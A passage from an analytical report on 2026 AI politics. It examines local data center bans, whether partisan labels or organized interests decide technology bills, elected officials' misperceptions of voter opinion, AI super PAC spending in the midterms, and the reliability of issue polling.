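Trump won Ohio, Kansas and Florida in 2024, so 15 of the 17 bans came from states he carried. Voters in Republican states thus adopted a stricter limit than the temporary pause that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Some of the towns with bans may lean Democratic, and Ohio has so many bans partly because residents there can force a public vote on township zoning.

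The reasons voters gave had little to do with either party. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), from Fox Business, whose audience leans right, stressed energy bills, land use and local control. Capital B, a news outlet for Black communities, stressed utility costs and pollution, and its article *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) described a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. Despite their different politics, both outlets treated household bills as a main concern.

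By the standards of Jacobson and colleagues, a town vote on a data center avoids most of what triggers party loyalty. The complaint is about a utility bill or a well, the policy area is zoning, and the people arguing are neighbors. A national moratorium turns the same complaint into a federal restriction on an industry. Its best-known supporters are two democratic socialists, and a Republican president opposes it. The local campaigns therefore probably avoided some of the partisan labels that the national bill attracts.

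The local votes do not show that partisan labels are why the national bill has not advanced, or that a bill with other sponsors would do much better. A Kansas resident can vote to keep a data center out of their county and still welcome it in the next county or in Texas, where it would raise other people's utility bills. A national pause would stop construction everywhere, including in places that want the tax revenue and construction jobs. Local measures also reach the ballot mostly where a project has already angered people, so the 41 contests are not a representative sample of the country.

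Polls on local projects also show party differences, even without famous sponsors. Toscano and Stone found that Democrats strongly opposed candidates who would speed up permits for power plants serving data centers, while Republicans nationally were close to neutral. Republican voters may be following the president, or they may like faster permits for most things. A poll could distinguish these explanations by randomly varying whether a proposed limit covered the respondent's county or the whole country, and whether it was attributed to Sanders, a Republican governor or no one.

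The national proposal also needs much broader agreement than the local ones. A majority of one town's voters can adopt a ban, though a developer may sue and a state legislature may overrule the town. The moratorium bill would need 60 senators and Trump's signature.

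## Whether labels decide outcomes or follow from interests

Voters who ban data centers in their town make law directly. Elected officials decide most other questions, and they follow majority opinion less closely than one might expect. Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, compared public opinion with state policy on ten prominent issues in all 50 states. Policy matched the majority's view in 59% of the 500 cases, compared with the 50% that random choices would have matched.

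If this 59% applies equally to policies that most people favor and policies that most people oppose, a policy has a 59% chance of being in force with majority support and a 41% chance without it. A label that turned a majority into a minority would then lower a policy's chances by 18 points, but the labels in the surveys rarely did that. Sanders's name seemed to lower support for his stock tax by about 5 points, to 64%. If labels regularly stop AI proposals from becoming law, they probably do so mainly by influencing politicians.

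### Four explanations for a failed bill

Suppose Congress rejects a public computing center after opponents call it socialist, and the sponsor can change only one thing before trying again the next year.

If the label caused the defeat, a better name should help, even though the same people would gain and lose from the bill.

If organized interests caused the defeat, people chose labels to suit positions they already held, and a new name would not help. Companies that rent out computing power would lose customers to the center whatever it was called, and their lobbyists would find another label to attack it with. Paying those companies to run the center might win them over.

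Procedure and party leaders could also have decided the outcome. If so, the same bill, still called socialist, should pass once somebody attaches it to the annual defense bill or a new majority leader schedules a vote.

People may instead oppose the bill because it is bad. In that case, those who like both its name and its sponsor should object too, and fixing the bill should win some of them back.

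Sanders's stock tax may have a defect of this kind. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government took property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. Sanders's tax would take half of each company's shares. If courts treated the shares like the raisins, the federal government would owe shareholders about $7 trillion by Sanders's own estimate of the fund's value, which is roughly what it spends in a year.

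Supporters can reply that the bill imposes a tax, which courts do not ordinarily treat as a taking. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population unless it is a tax on income, and a tax on owning shares might count as direct. Supporters might then argue that it is a tax on doing business as a corporation, which the Court allowed in 1911. Nobody knows how the Court would rule. The legal problem would remain even if a popular Republican sponsored the bill and called it a patriot dividend. It is much smaller for the Intel purchase because Intel agreed to the deal.

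### What the cases favor

The last column of this table gives the explanation that seems to fit each case best, though most cases fit more than one.

| Case | Supporters' term | Opponents' term | Leading sponsor | Outcome | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority, 1933 | Public power | "Creeping socialism" | Roosevelt (D) | Enacted and kept | Interests |
| COMSAT, a private satellite company, 1962 | Private enterprise | "Giveaway" | Kennedy (D) | Enacted | Leaders |
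| Sematech chip subsidy, 1987 | Defense | Industrial policy | Pentagon advisers; Reagan (R) signed | Funded until 1996 | Procedure |
| Advanced Technology Program grants, 1988 | Competitiveness | "Corporate welfare" | Clinton (D), from 1993 | Replaced in 2007 | Procedure |
| Net neutrality rules, 2015 | Net neutrality | "Obamacare for the Internet" | Obama (D) | Repealed, restored, struck down | Leaders |
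| Federal 5G network, 2018 | National security | "Nationalized" | No party leader | Dropped within days | Interests |
| Limits on American platforms, 2021–22 | Fighting monopoly | Helping China | Members of both parties | No floor vote | Interests |
| CHIPS Act subsidies, 2022 | Competing with China | "Corporate welfare" | Biden (D) | Enacted | Interests |
| Forced sale of TikTok, 2024 | Foreign control | A ban | Members of both parties | Enacted, enforced late | Interests |
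| Preemption of state AI laws, 2025 | Ending a "patchwork" | Blocking the states | Cruz and Trump (R) | Senate removed it | Interests |
| Government stake in Intel, 2025 | National security | "A step toward socialism" | Trump (R) | Completed, in court | Procedure |
| Sanders's stock tax, 2026 | Sovereign wealth fund | "Nationalization" | Sanders (independent) | No vote | All four |
| Local data center limits, 2026 | Utility bills, local control | Lost jobs and taxes | No party leader | Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 contests | Procedure |

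An explanation based on interests fits best where an organized group had much to lose or gain, such as the wireless companies threatened by a federal 5G network or the musicians whom Tennessee's AI law protects. An explanation based on procedure fits Sematech, which was part of a defense bill, and the Intel purchase, which needed no vote. Leaders also mattered to the CHIPS Act, which House Republican leaders turned against at the last minute.

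Three cases come close to testing what happens when a program's name changes but its beneficiaries stay the same. Two are evidence against the view that labels decide outcomes. Congress stopped funding the Advanced Technology Program even after it was renamed, and no Republican voted for a climate bill called the Inflation Reduction Act. The AI Safety Institute is some evidence for that view, because testing continued after Lutnick removed "safety" from its name, but he also changed its duties, and no powerful group was trying to close it. Names may matter most when little else is at stake.

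The thirteen cases in this report cannot settle the question, partly because of how they were selected. People remember them because somebody used a memorable label, but most bills die without one. The CREATE AI Act, for example, has attracted no hostile nickname and still has not reached the House floor. The cases also leave out proposals that politicians dropped in private for fear of being called socialists, where the label might have mattered most. The interest explanation is also suspect because, once the outcome is known, one can nearly always find a group that wanted it.

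State legislatures would offer a better test. Legislators often copy bills from other states, so a researcher could collect hundreds of nearly identical AI bills and compare how many passed depending on who sponsored them and what opponents called them. States whose legislators use harsher labels probably differ in other ways too, but hundreds of bills would make it easier to adjust for those differences than 13 famous ones would.

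### Why politicians may fear a label that voters ignore

Legislators may misjudge what their voters think. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates in October 2014, asking them to estimate how many people in their districts agreed with various policies. They compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used the same questions.

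| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

The politicians could tell more liberal districts from more conservative ones, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right. Both parties made this mistake, Republicans more than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were generalizing from the people who contacted them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. If this explanation is right, a politician could mistake a few dozen calls complaining about "socialist" AI rules for the district's opinion.

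Later research has confirmed the error but not the reason for it. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians underestimated it. Conservative citizens were not generally more likely to contact politicians, except on pensions.

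Politicians may also overestimate their constituents' conservatism by less than it seems. In *Beyond the mean* (Dias, Lucas and Sheffer, 2026), nearly 800 Canadian local politicians placed their average constituent on a left-right scale and drew how all their constituents were spread along it. The drawings contained about half as much conservative bias as the placements. Politicians tended to start with constituents who resembled themselves, which pushed right-leaning politicians' estimates further right and partly corrected everyone else's. Unelected officials, lobbyists and journalists likewise seem to overestimate how much the public agrees with them, according to research by Alexander Furnas described in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024).

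These studies did not cover AI. If the polls are right, a Republican legislator who assumes that constituents want less regulation of everything would misjudge many of them on AI. Researchers could check whether legislators make this mistake by asking them to estimate their district's support for mandatory testing. Correcting it might change votes, since Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which one poll of constituents, or a few dozen phone calls, changed how legislators voted. But the Niskanen Center describes work by Adam Thal in which correcting politicians' beliefs about their constituents' financial struggles did not change the politicians' opinions. Both results could be right, because legislators sometimes vote against their own opinions to please their district.

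Some politicians may have a better reason to fear a label, since they know exactly whose votes they need. Suppose 40% of the voters in a safely Republican state are Republicans, and a quarter of those vote in the primary. That is 10% of the state's voters, so a challenger needs the support of just over 5% to defeat the senator. A phrase like "Sanders's plan" could therefore end the senator's career while barely changing statewide opinion. Among Republicans in general, 48% supported the stock tax with Sanders's name attached, but that would be little comfort to the senator because primary voters tend to be more committed partisans.

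### What AI money bought in 2026

Legislators also have to consider who will fund the next campaign against them. Two networks of super PACs spent much of the AI industry's political money in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

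AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The figures in this table come from that article and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
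| South Carolina, Senate | Two super PACs tied to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
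| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one aim of the industry-backed groups is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. If that was their aim in New York, they only partly succeeded. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's allies had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents.

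The plainest use of a partisan label came in the Kansas race, where Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an ad that praised AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group had its own reasons to oppose regulation and paid to associate it with two famous politicians, as we would expect if labels follow from interests. In South Carolina, the Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline", a label that helped her or at least did not hurt her.

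These results do not show that the money was useless. Democrats did well nationally, so many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and some might have done worse without the money. A high success rate would not have shown that the money worked, either. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, told a newsletter that its side had won 86 of 93 races. But White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

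Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that the AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of their influence may come from the threat to spend, which works on legislators whether or not the spending moves voters. But that threat has not yet produced the federal law Leading the Future wants, and it is less frightening after this year. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

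### Whether the majorities would survive a campaign

All this assumes that the polls found real majorities for politicians to ignore. A skeptic can argue that most of those majorities are shallow. Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias. In an American experiment from the 1970s, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a similar group, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. An AI poll that asks only whether people support a new safety rule could have the same problem.

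Many AI polls also omit what a policy would cost, and respondents have seldom heard from anyone who would spend money to defeat it. California's billionaire tax, Proposition 40, is a warning. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, including their ownership of companies, mainly to pay for health care. It wasn't about AI, but like Sanders's stock tax, it was a single large charge on a few rich owners.

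A University of California, Berkeley, poll in early 2026 found 52% of voters in favor of California's proposed billionaire tax (KQED, *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax*, 2026). In May the Public Policy Institute of California found 54% of likely voters in favor (*Becerra Hilton lead governors race majority back billionaire wealth tax*). By late October the same pollster found 52% opposed (Political Wire, *Majority Now Oppose California Billionaire’s Tax*, 2026). On Election Day the measure got 47.2% of the vote.

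Opponents of California's wealth tax spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Governor Newsom, a Democrat, also campaigned against the tax, as did the state teachers' association and Planned Parenthood. They argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* estimated that the state would eventually lose a net $25 billion in income tax because billionaires would leave, and it raised constitutional objections. The advertising, the governor or the arguments could have turned voters against the tax. A hostile party label doesn't explain the result, because the opposition included much of the tax's own political side.

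The better-funded side does not always win a ballot measure. In 2021, Maine voters passed a measure to stop a power line with 59% of the vote, although opponents had raised $71.9 million and supporters $27.9 million. Two years later, Maine voted on replacing its two main private electric utilities with a public one. Opponents raised $39.9 million and supporters $1.2 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 3, Pine Tree Power Company Initiative (2023)*, and the measure lost by 70% to 30%.

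The 2023 vote is the closest thing to a real election on Sanders's kind of proposal, and Sanders endorsed the measure. The ballot described the new company as "Nonprofit, Customer-owned", while opponents warned that the state would "seize" the grid and create a "government-controlled utility". The official wording was about as favorable as supporters of the label explanation could ask for, but the measure still failed. The proposal also had a substantial cost. Opponents estimated the debt at $13.5 billion, and a study paid for by the state's utility regulator projected higher rates in the short term, according to The Maine Wire (2023).

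Sierra Club's *On Tuesday, Voters in Maine Get a Chance to Replace For-Profit Utilities* cites two polls taken before the vote. One, commissioned by the Climate and Community Project, found a tie at 37%, and the other, by a university, had the measure losing 56% to 31%. By either poll, nearly all undecided people must have ended up voting no or staying home. People who are unsure about a complicated change often prefer to keep what they have, and the many people who answer "unsure" in polls on AI ownership may do the same.

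*Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021), from the Democratic data firm Catalist, describes research that compared issue polls with ballot results. The two were strongly correlated, and the polls had no general tilt to the left or right, but they overstated support for popular measures. This suggests that a real vote on an AI proposal would usually be closer than its polls indicate, but not that most proposals that poll well would lose.

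Sanders's stock tax is more exposed to this problem than mandatory testing is. Verasight's respondents read no argument against the tax, and the companies it targets could afford a campaign larger than California's. In the Maryland survey, by contrast, 79% wanted testing after hearing the case against regulation, though a briefing is much milder than months of hostile advertising.
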